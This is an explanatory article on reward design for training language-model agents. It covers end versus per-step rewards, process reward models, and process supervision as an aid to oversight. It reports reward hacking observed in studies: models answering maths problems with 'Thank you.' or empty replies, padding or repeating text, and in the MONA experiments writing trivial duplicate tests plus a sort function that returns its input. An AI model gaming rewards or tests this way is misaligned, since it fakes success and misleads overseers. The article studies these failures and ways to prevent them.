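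Zhu and colleagues also tracked step quality during training, using a fixed set of 512 states for each task. In the coding task, the episode reward rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. Step scores tended to fall in FrozenLake too.

Some of the lower-scoring steps may have been sensible for the agent that took them. Each program in the coding task is scored as if it were the last, so a rough draft that reveals which tests are hard scores badly even if it helps the agent on the next turn. Each FrozenLake move is scored as if the agent will play perfectly afterwards, which favours the shortest route even when it runs beside a row of holes. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes might do better on a route farther from the holes.

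### Why an end reward tolerates mistakes

If an attempt earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests on any turn, an error that the agent later repairs does not lower its reward. GRPO even reinforces the error along with everything else in the successful attempt. *MTDrive* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, makes the same point about a poor first turn followed by a good second one.

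Over many attempts, a wrong first program still lowers the chance of success, but by less and less as the agent gets better at repairs. Suppose the coding assistant's first program passes with probability $p$, and each later turn repairs a failing program with probability $r$. The chance of passing within $T$ turns is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)(1-r)^{T-1}$$

A wrong first program lowers this chance by $(1-r)^{T-1}$. With ten turns, that is 63 percentage points if $r$ is 5%, but 23 points if $r$ is 15%. Early in training, getting better at repairs also raises the chance of success more than getting better at first programs. If $p$ is 40% and $r$ is 5%, raising $p$ by one point adds about 0.6 points to the chance of success, while raising $r$ by one point adds about 3.4, because the agent can use the improvement in up to nine turns.

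This explains why training would mostly improve repairs, but not why ordinary steps got worse. In this example, a wrong first program never raises the chance of success, so the true advantage is always higher for a correct one. The decline could come from noise in how GRPO assigns credit, from side effects of the changes that improved repairs, or from a habit of submitting rough drafts to get feedback. The experiments don't separate these causes.

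### When turns are scarce

An agent that relies on repairs needs enough turns to make them. In the table, the original assistant has $p$ = 40% and $r$ = 5%, and the trained one has $p$ = 25% and $r$ = 15%. These figures are made up and exaggerate the difference.

| Turns allowed | Original assistant passes | Trained assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 62% | 83% |

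Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they limited the number of turns. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts. InterCode-SQL is a benchmark of database queries.

| Task (full number of turns) | Original, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Original, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
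| Coding (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter version of the model lowered its coding score from 42.8% to 31.5% when it had a quarter of the turns, but raised it from 56.8% to 66.5% when it had all of them. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in a quarter of the turns, but a single correct program solves any of the coding tasks, so the models could have done much better on those.

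Part of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity with a shorter turn limit. The prompt stated the limit for both models, but the trained model had always had the full number of turns during training and may have learned to spread its work across all of them.

Mistakes also matter more when the agent can't undo them, as in the financial and database operations that Zhu and colleagues give as examples. An end reward penalises an irreversible mistake if the mistake makes a training attempt fail, but the danger is greater when the agent practises on a copy of a database that it can always restore and then works on the real one. The final check can also miss damage that the agent has only partly repaired, for example if it sends a payment to the wrong account and then pays the right one.

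### Three remedies

Zhu and colleagues first tried giving the agent better information about its steps. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move with its exact value made performance more stable across turn limits. PPO also helped, as did GiGPO, which compares steps that several attempts took from the same state. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of FrozenLake tasks after training with GiGPO, 38.5% with PPO, and 28.7% with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 40.4% with PPO but only 34.6% with GiGPO, barely above the original model's 34.0%.

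After GiGPO training, the smaller model also chose better single moves in FrozenLake than the original. GiGPO uses only the final result, so an agent's steps can improve without being scored separately if the algorithm divides credit for that result among them well enough. GiGPO did not consistently improve single steps in the coding task, where states seldom repeat.

BFCL has no exact step scores, and neither GiGPO nor PPO made much difference there. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model solved 3.0% of tasks before training, 2.5% after GRPO, 3.4% after GiGPO and 4.2% after PPO. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate each action from 0 to 10 before it ran, but the ratings did not consistently help. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) obtains step scores from programs that can already solve the task, so this approach works only where such a program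 exists.

The third remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the reward at the end but varies the number of turns allowed. For each group of attempts at a task, it picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt includes the limit and the turns remaining, and an attempt that runs out of turns earns a reward of 0.

| Turns allowed at test time | Average gain from BudgetMix |
|---|---|
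| 25% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 5.3 points |
| 75% | 4.0 points |
| 100% | 1.3 points |

These averages cover both model sizes, all four tasks and all three training algorithms. Step quality stayed stable or improved slightly during BudgetMix training, and the repair example suggests why. If the limit varies evenly from one to ten turns and $r$ is 15%, a wrong first program lowers the average chance of success by 54 percentage points, compared with 23 when the assistant always has ten turns. The gains at short limits also reflect practice, since only the BudgetMix models had trained with such limits. Still, much of the weakness came from how the agents practised, and BudgetMix training reduced it without per-step rewards.

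### The same agent with a reward for each turn

Zhu and colleagues mostly compare a trained model with the same model before training. These comparisons show what happened to steps under an end reward, but not whether a step reward would have done better. The TRACE experiments by Tao and colleagues give some idea of how much an end reward can achieve alone. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored only 7.2 on BrowseComp-Plus before training, and GRPO with an end reward raised that score by about four fifths as much as TRACE did.

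*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training more directly and also measures behaviour. One task was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had three turns of up to three moves each, and every puzzle needed at least five moves, which left little room to correct mistakes.

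Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO in three ways on a puzzle that involves moving boxes onto targets. Solving the puzzle earned a reward of 10. The model also earned smaller rewards for putting a box on its target and for using the right format, and it received a small penalty for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. An action is effective if it contributes to a valid movement of the box.

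| Reward | Puzzles solved | Effective actions |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only, at the end | 38.3% | 69.5% |
| All rewards added up and given at the end | 50.8% | 84.5% |
| Each reward given on its own turn | 65.6% | 98.7% |

The middle row helps separate the effect of what the reward measures from the effect of when it arrives. Adding the smaller rewards at the end raised the success rate by about 12 points, and moving them to their own turns raised it by another 15. The last two versions have the same total reward, so the second gain should come from better credit assignment rather than a new goal. Every success rate is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that the test had 128 puzzles and that the 15-point gain is probably 19 puzzles.

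In a simpler search task, a 7-billion-parameter model could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer a question. Before training, it got 4.7% of the answers right. After GRPO with only an end reward, it never ran a successful search and got no answers right. With the search rewards added to the end reward, it always called the tool successfully and got 33.5% right, and with separate credit for the search turn it got 50.1%. The timing of the credit may not explain all of this last gain, because the per-turn method also normalised the search rewards and the answer reward separately, which can give the small search rewards more weight than they have in a single sum.

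The advantage was smaller when Wei and colleagues trained a search agent with PPO and had a large language model judge each turn. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the agent gave exact answers 44.7% of the time, compared with 43.2% when it was trained with an end reward. Correctly formatted attempts rose from 89.5% to 99.9%, but the judge's score included formatting and the end reward did not.

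Treating every turn as a separate training example gave much worse results. Agents trained this way with per-turn rewards often scored well on single turns but got only 29.3% of the answers right. This resembles the drawback of myopic training, because a search can score well without leading to the answer. Splitting the attempts into turns also lowered accuracy, to 33.5%, when the reward depended only on the final answer, so the per-turn rewards were not the only problem.

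### Too many turns or too few

Rewards also affect how many turns an agent uses. In Wei and colleagues' search task, the judge gave 0.1 for the right format and 0.3 for useful results, then subtracted a penalty multiplied by the number of searches so far. If an agent makes three well-formatted searches and each returns text that contains the answer, each search scores less than the one before.

| Penalty | First search | Second search | Third search |
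|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Without a penalty, an agent that finds the answer on its first search can earn another 0.8 by finding it twice more. In the experiment, agents trained without the penalty took too many turns or an erratic number of them. A penalty of 0.1 reduced unnecessary searches and gave the best accuracy, while 0.3 lowered accuracy, probably because it penalized second searches that the agent needed.

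Designers can also use the end reward to discourage extra turns. *ASTRA* (2026) trained the same agent with three different end rewards, changing nothing else. When the reward measured only how much of the task the agent completed, the number of turns rose sharply until training collapsed. When it measured only how efficiently the agent used its tools, the agent made too few calls and training also collapsed, though later. Training was stable with a combined score that is high only if both measures are high.

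A simple count of calls doesn't distinguish useful calls from wasted ones. *CARE-PO* (2026) describes agents that search aimlessly, check results they have already confirmed, or repeat an earlier call almost exactly. Some repeat the same call until they reach the limit and never answer. The *CARE-PO* reward doubles the penalty for a repeated call. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports that other agents stop too early and guess, and that training with an outcome reward lowered its models' accuracy on average.

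Per-turn rewards can also do harm. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained customer-service agents that talked to a simulated user. Simple per-turn rewards lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points because they did not match the differences between good and bad attempts. For example, an agent earns the same reward for looking up a customer's order even if it then refunds the wrong item. The researchers then used recorded attempts to check how well each reward distinguished success from failure, and adjusted the rewards accordingly.

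## What happens when a model scores every step during training?

Most of the per-turn rewards in the last section came from fixed rules or from a general language model acting as a judge. A process reward model (PRM) instead learns from labelled examples, so it can score steps that nobody could write a rule for. PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions, but they have worked much less well as a training reward. Some models trained on PRM scores stopped solving the problems and learned to write whatever scored well, including "Thank you." in reply to a mathematics question.

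### How to build a PRM and what the labels cost

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built theirs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. (They are a different team from the Cheng and colleagues who counted useful steps in ALFWorld.) They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that gives a single score, and trained the model to tell right steps from wrong ones. They adjusted only the new layer for three passes over the data, then the whole model for a fourth. The finished PRM scores each step after reading the question and everything up to that step, but nothing later.

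The labels came from PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human judgements that Lightman and colleagues published. If each judgement took 30 seconds, all of them would have taken about 6,700 hours. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators qualified by matching more than 75% of a set of reference labels, so up to a quarter of the final labels could be wrong.

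Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations replace the annotators with computing time. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step means generating 80 more partial solutions.

Pisano and Navigli get exact labels from a planning program. In puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, the program works out the shortest solution from any position, so it can grade any move:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
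| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Will have to be undone | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not on a shortest solution | 0.75 |
| On a shortest solution | 1 |

This produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems without a GPU. PRMs trained on both these labels and the older collections scored steps more accurately, in mathematics and elsewhere. But the scores that a PRM trained this way gives to steps in a proof or a software repair are still guesses.

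### Why a good judge can be a bad target

Cheng and colleagues tested their PRM on 1,024 solutions to each problem in a competition set. A single solution was right 42.4% of the time, a majority vote 57.4%, and the solution with the best PRM score 62.6%. The PRM was much less impressive at finding the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score was 57.5 out of 100, slightly better than the best earlier result.

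A scorer can make many such mistakes and still choose well, because the model that wrote the 1,024 solutions was never trained on the scores. Suppose the PRM overrates a phrase that appears in one solution in a thousand. A set of ten solutions will rarely contain it. During training, though, the phrase earns a high reward whenever it appears, so it becomes more common, and after enough updates it may be in every solution. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the learned scorer as the proxy.

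In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested for this effect with a second PRM that was not used in training. A model trained to maximize the first PRM's scores for whole solutions averaged 0.508 on that PRM but only 0.033 on the second. A model trained with their own method, described below, averaged 0.201 on the first and 0.142 on the second. Both models answered less than 2% of these hard problems correctly, so the first model's high score reflected what one particular PRM happens to score highly.

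They also found that the PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on a standard set of competition problems, but much less well on harder ones, where many correct solutions got low scores. This is a problem because step scores are most useful when every attempt fails and the final answer gives no signal, which happens on very hard problems.

### Adding scores up or taking the worst

Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of a flawed answer scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2, with the mistake in the fourth step. It gives both steps of a sound answer 0.6. The flawed answer totals 2.1 and the sound one 1.2, so training on the total favours the flawed answer. Scoring each answer by its lowest step score instead gives the flawed answer −0.8 and the sound one 0.6.

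Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, giving each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues replaced this with the lowest score. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an answer of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The two rules treat the flawed answer very differently.

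| Step | Score | Credit from adding up | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding the step scores gives the opening steps a large reward even though they lead to a mistake. Inserting one more 0.9 step would raise the total to 3.0. Under the worst-step rule, padding doesn't increase the reward, and the credit stays within the range of a single score however long the answer is.

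The change needs only a few lines of code. Before the usual addition, the algorithm multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the fourth step of the flawed answer gets more than 99.9% of the weight, and the weighted scores add up to about −0.8. The two equal steps of the sound answer share the weight equally, so their weighted scores add up to 0.6.

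Adding up step rewards can also favour short answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the step reward as the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a model can raise its total by writing fewer steps. One step with a 90% chance of being correct gets about −0.11, while ten such steps total about −1.05. Whether adding rewards leads to padding or to missing steps depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale.

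The worst-step rule has drawbacks too. In the example, steps 1 to 3 were correct but get the same −0.8 as the mistake. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a method that penalizes the error without penalizing the correct steps before it. The rule is also sensitive to false alarms, because a single one can decide the reward for the whole answer. If a PRM wrongly marks down 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, a perfect ten-step answer has a 40% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

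### Training on each rule

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems, sampling eight answers to each problem. Some runs used only the PRM's scores, and others used only a check of the final answer. A third group used the PRM's scores on every problem and also checked the final answers to a random tenth of them.

When the step scores were added together, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed by training step 25 (a training step is one update of the model), even with the 800 answer checks. By training step 80, the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps.

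The table gives average scores with the worst-step rule. *Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3 for the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that run's five benchmark scores average 48.3.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
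| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

PRM scores alone therefore did about as well as answer checks. On one benchmark, runs that used the PRM matched the accuracy of answer-checked training in about 30% as many training steps. That saving does not account for the 800,000 human labels or the computing time for scoring every step.

Combining the two rewards gave the best average for all three models. The 53.3 to 48.3 lead is less solid than it looks because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average gain on the other four was less than one point. Cheng and colleagues also reported only the best saved version from each run, so these scores don't show what happened later in the PRM-only runs.

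At step 270 of the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. The team saw this kind of reward hacking in every PRM-only experiment. The worst-step rule delayed but did not prevent it.

### Three ways to score well without solving the problem

When the step scores were added up, the models learned to think about a problem without solving it. Sentences that plan an approach score well because they are rarely wrong, while a calculation can contain an error. One model that had to compute a sum of trigonometric terms wrote seven steps, such as combining the constant terms and applying known identities, but never calculated anything.

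Other models put their whole answer into a single step. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, so a model could do this by never leaving a blank line. Models learned to do so because of a badly chosen baseline, which subtracted the average step score of the other answers once for every step. If that average is 0.2 and two answers each have a total of 0.6, the one written as a single step ends up with 0.4 and the one written as three steps ends up with 0. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token.

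The most common hack in PRM-only training was to write no solution. The models produced "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty reply. A PRM that scores a step without access to later ones can't detect that no solution follows, and a polite opening contains no error. The worst-step rule doesn't help, because an answer with one harmless step has no bad step. Checking some final answers protects against this hack, since an empty reply is never right.

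The answer check also failed in one run. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that passed the check because they still ended in the right result. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to answers flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the model began repeating itself in slightly different words, which the detector missed.

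Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative PRMs, which write out an assessment before giving a score, would detect such tricks. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes similar failures with generative scorers. When the reward was 40% the average step score and 60% a verdict on the whole solution, models wrote more and more steps, because trivial correct steps raise the average, just as repeated steps can raise the share that matches a reference solution. Another way of combining the scores led models to write solutions with only one step. Without strict format rules, models also added further solutions after the one requested.

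Repetition appears outside mathematics too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model in training wrote critiques of other models' answers, and its process reward measured how well they matched human critiques. Late in training it kept repeating the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to look for repeated arguments first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed penalty of 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the right answer. Such fixes work against tricks the designer has already seen.

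### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

The DeepSeek team tried process reward models (PRMs) early in developing its R1 model and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons the team gave in 2025. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a separate retraining process to stay useful.

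The experiments above support most of this. The F1 score of 57.5 shows how hard it is to judge steps, and the single-step answers show what can happen when steps are defined by blank lines. Retraining is expensive because the old labels don't cover the policy's new exploits, so someone has to label new solutions. "Inevitably" fits PRM-only training but is too strong for training that also checks answers.

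Besides objecting to scoring steps, DeepSeek avoided using learned models to score whole answers in its reasoning training, because it expected the model being trained to exploit them at large scale. It was willing to reward the way a solution was written when a simple rule could measure it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the model mixed languages and was hard to read, so the team added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

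*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports little success even where a program could check intermediate results. One task was to work out the price of a dish from a list of statements comparing prices. Half the questions had no answer, and the right response to those was "Unknown". Three small models trained with GRPO on the final response learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right exactly half the time.

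The researchers tried to fix this with step rewards. They split the reasoning by sentence, line or explicit tag, and scored the steps with a judge model, rules that checked the intermediate prices, or a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful signal on either task. The researchers don't report figures for these attempts and did not train a PRM, so the result is little evidence of how well a good PRM would have done. It does suggest that noisy scores are not the only obstacle, because the price rules checked against the true values.

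Adding one correct solution to each group of five attempts worked. Every group then contained a success for GRPO to compare the failures with. On the price task, this raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 99.3%, though a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached only 60.6%. The method requires a full correct solution to every training problem, which a program could generate for this task.

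### Letting the final check decide

Agrawal and colleagues use a PRM only when checking the answers gives no information. If some attempts in a group are right and others wrong, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If all are right, it does nothing. Only when all of them fail does it use step scores, adding up each step's score and the later ones and comparing the sums across the group:

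$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of attempt $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group.

The PRM is used often, even though it is a fallback. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 41.7% of the problems in the MATH collection and 79.2% of those in a harder set.

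The experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model separate the effect of the gate from that of the step scores. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checks only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One PRM score for the whole solution, always on | 10.0% |
| One PRM score for the whole solution, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Step scores, always on | 21.7% |
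| Step scores, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Both kinds of process reward model (PRM) score did better than answer checks alone when a gate limited the PRM to problems that the answer check could not settle, and worse without the gate. Using the gate mattered more than how the PRM divided credit among the steps.

The gain over GRPO was 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains, in which a rise from 6.67% to 10% on one small benchmark counts as almost 50%.

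The VeriGate paper also proves that the method's advantages stay the same if every sum in a group rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. A phrase that raises the sums of all the attempts equally is therefore not rewarded. But the proof doesn't cover padding, which can make one attempt look better than another. Suppose two attempts fail and every step in both scores 0.8, but one attempt has five steps and the other two. The sums are 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 for the longer attempt, and 1.6 and 0.8 for the shorter one. The mean is about 2.1, so the first three steps of the longer attempt get positive advantages and both steps of the shorter one get negative advantages, although the PRM gave every step the same score.

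The gate limits the damage because the PRM stops influencing training on a problem as soon as one attempt succeeds. If the model never solves a problem, the PRM's influence lasts throughout training. Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of reward hacking used such problems, and almost no answers were correct with any method. The comparison shows that VeriGate reduced exploitation of the PRM, but not that training with the PRM taught the model to solve the problems.

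### Feedback on every token from a teacher

A stronger language model can also score a weaker one's attempts without any step labels. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

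where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. A token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.3 and the student 0.1 gets about +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.02, it gets about −1.61. Because the student wrote the text, the teacher comments on the mistakes that the student really makes, which it can't do when the student only imitates the teacher's solutions.

The teacher has to read each attempt once. By a common rule of thumb, reading or writing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. An 8-billion-parameter student needs about 64 billion calculations for each token it writes and learns from, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher adds another 64 billion. This doubles the computation per attempt, but the student gets thousands of separate signals from each attempt instead of one pass or fail.

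The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) compares the compute used by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. An 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME problems reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. The same starting model reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, so the tenfold reduction applies only to someone who already has one.

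Averaged over the student's own attempts, the total reward can never be above zero, and it is zero only when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. Padding and empty replies therefore earn nothing unless the teacher would have written them too. But the best possible student is then a copy of the teacher. The student gets negative rewards for the tokens of a correct, shorter proof that the teacher would rarely write, and it is rewarded for repeating the teacher's typical mistakes. A designer who wants the student to outperform the teacher has to bring back a reward for the result.

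Self-distillation replaces the larger teacher model with the student itself, given extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) or the error messages from a failed program in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026). By the same rule of thumb, the teacher's reading adds only about a quarter to the compute for each token, or somewhat more when the added information is long. How much the student can learn is limited by how well it can use that information. If it can't make sense of an error message, its probabilities hardly change and it learns little. A teacher that has seen the answer may also favour stating it early, which a student without the answer can copy only by guessing.

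### When step scores have held up

In the experiments with PRMs, the clearest difference between success and failure was whether the reward included a check of the final answer. The check didn't have to cover every problem. *Logs of PURE*, the training records for *Stop Summation*, reports an average score of 48.3 with known answers to 80 of the 8,000 problems, 53.3 with 800, and 50.9 with all 8,000. AMC23 again accounts for most of the gap between the last two, so the gap is weak evidence that more answers do harm. But 80 answers gave no improvement over the PRM-only average.

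The same records weaken the case against adding up step scores. When answers to all 8,000 problems were available, training with addition was also stable, and the model reached 51.2, about the same as with the worst-step rule. Addition caused a collapse when the PRM supplied most of the reward. VeriGate also adds up scores, but it remained stable because answer checks determine the reward whenever possible.

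The check can also limit step scores to successful attempts, the opposite of what VeriGate does. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of models that already solved many problems in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They measured how much each step raised the probability of the right answer, and penalized overlong solutions mainly at the steps that raised it least. A step earned a positive reward only if it took the probability above its previous high, so a model couldn't earn reward twice for the same progress. These step rewards counted only when the final answer was right.

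A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 64% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, compared with 50.9% for the best competing method for shortening reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as with the best competing method (66.8% against 66.7%) and used about a tenth fewer tokens. The step scores were used only to choose among solutions already known to be correct, so errors in them could waste tokens but couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

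A PRM can still help for a while when no final check is available for training. Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run matched answer-checked training until it went wrong at training step 270. The PRM's scores were still rising then, and the team noticed the problem only because it was also recording the share of correct answers, which it did not use as a reward. Designers who train on step scores alone therefore still need some problems with known answers to know when to stop.

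## Does per-step feedback make an agent easier to oversee?

Rewarding steps can help an agent finish its task, but some AI safety researchers favor it for a different reason. A supervisor may be able to judge the steps even when nobody can reliably judge the final result. An agent that earns reward only for steps its supervisor understands has less incentive to learn a plan that nobody understands. In the experiments, however, step rewards prevented such plans only when training also ignored later rewards.

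### The argument for supervising steps

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of the idea, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A careless overseer would get a careless agent, but Christiano thought this was safer than an agent working hard toward the wrong goal. The drawback is that the agent is limited by its overseer's judgement. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even when better ones exist.

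In their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which they say owes much to Christiano's thinking, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought contrast two ways of building a system. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result. In a process-based system, people divide the task into parts they understand and supervise each part separately. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn to recommend whatever had led to high returns, whereas a process-based one would learn to recommend what a well-informed supervisor considers sensible before the results are known.

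Ought gives two reasons to prefer the process-based adviser. First, some tasks have no usable outcomes. Training a system on the 30-year effects of a policy would mean waiting 30 years, but an expert can check today whether each step of a forecast is reasonable. Second, outcome measures can't fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. A capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work.

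The essay also predicts that it will be hard to keep systems process-based. A designer can almost always improve a single measure by training all the parts together, but the parts then lose the separate meanings that people can check. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. One reader commented that the system's maintainers would have little reason to keep such a rule while under pressure to improve results. DeepSeek-R1's later success with outcome rewards fits the reader's view better.

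### Good step scores for bad tests

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether step rewards make an agent safer. It focused on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. A supervisor who judges one step at a time may find nothing wrong with any step.

In their coding task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a description of a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. Each of these two steps had its own reward:

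- For the tests, a second language model gave a score from 0 to 1 according to whether each test was valid and correct. It deliberately ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. This score had a weight of 0.1.
- For the program, the reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

Suppose the model can write either ten varied tests, of which its program will pass 80%, or ten copies of one easy test that its program will always pass. All the tests are correct. The table shows the test-writing step's credit, without the length penalty, when training counts both rewards and when it counts only the immediate one.

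| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests, both rewards | Credit for the tests, immediate reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts both rewards, so it reinforces easy tests. With a one-step horizon, easy and hard tests get the same credit, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier.

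Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with the ordinary method and with a one-step horizon, ten times each, using the same rewards. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than the one-step horizon but worse programs, as judged by a separate set of good tests that the model never saw.

One problem was to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the model with the ordinary horizon wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The model with the one-step horizon called Python's sorting function. Returning the input took eight fewer characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016, so with the easy test it scored slightly better than the correct solution. Later in training, the model with the ordinary horizon often wrote programs that always returned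 the same value.

The one-step horizon removed the model's reason to avoid varied tests, but it didn't teach the model to write them, because the score for the tests ignored coverage. A model that already tended to write trivial tests might have kept doing so. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected what it learned.

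### Looking one step ahead with a supervisor's foresight

An agent that counts only immediate rewards would normally be bad at long tasks. When the coding assistant from earlier sections writes a small test that reproduces a bug, the test doesn't repair anything, so a reward for repairs alone would give that turn nothing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a reward for how useful a supervisor expects the action to be later. They call the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

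$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the supervisor's approval. The supervisor might give a useful test an approval of 0.6 because it expects the repair to succeed 60% of the time from there. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all the rewards that the agent goes on to receive. MONA leaves them out, so only the supervisor's forecast can make the agent prepare for later steps.

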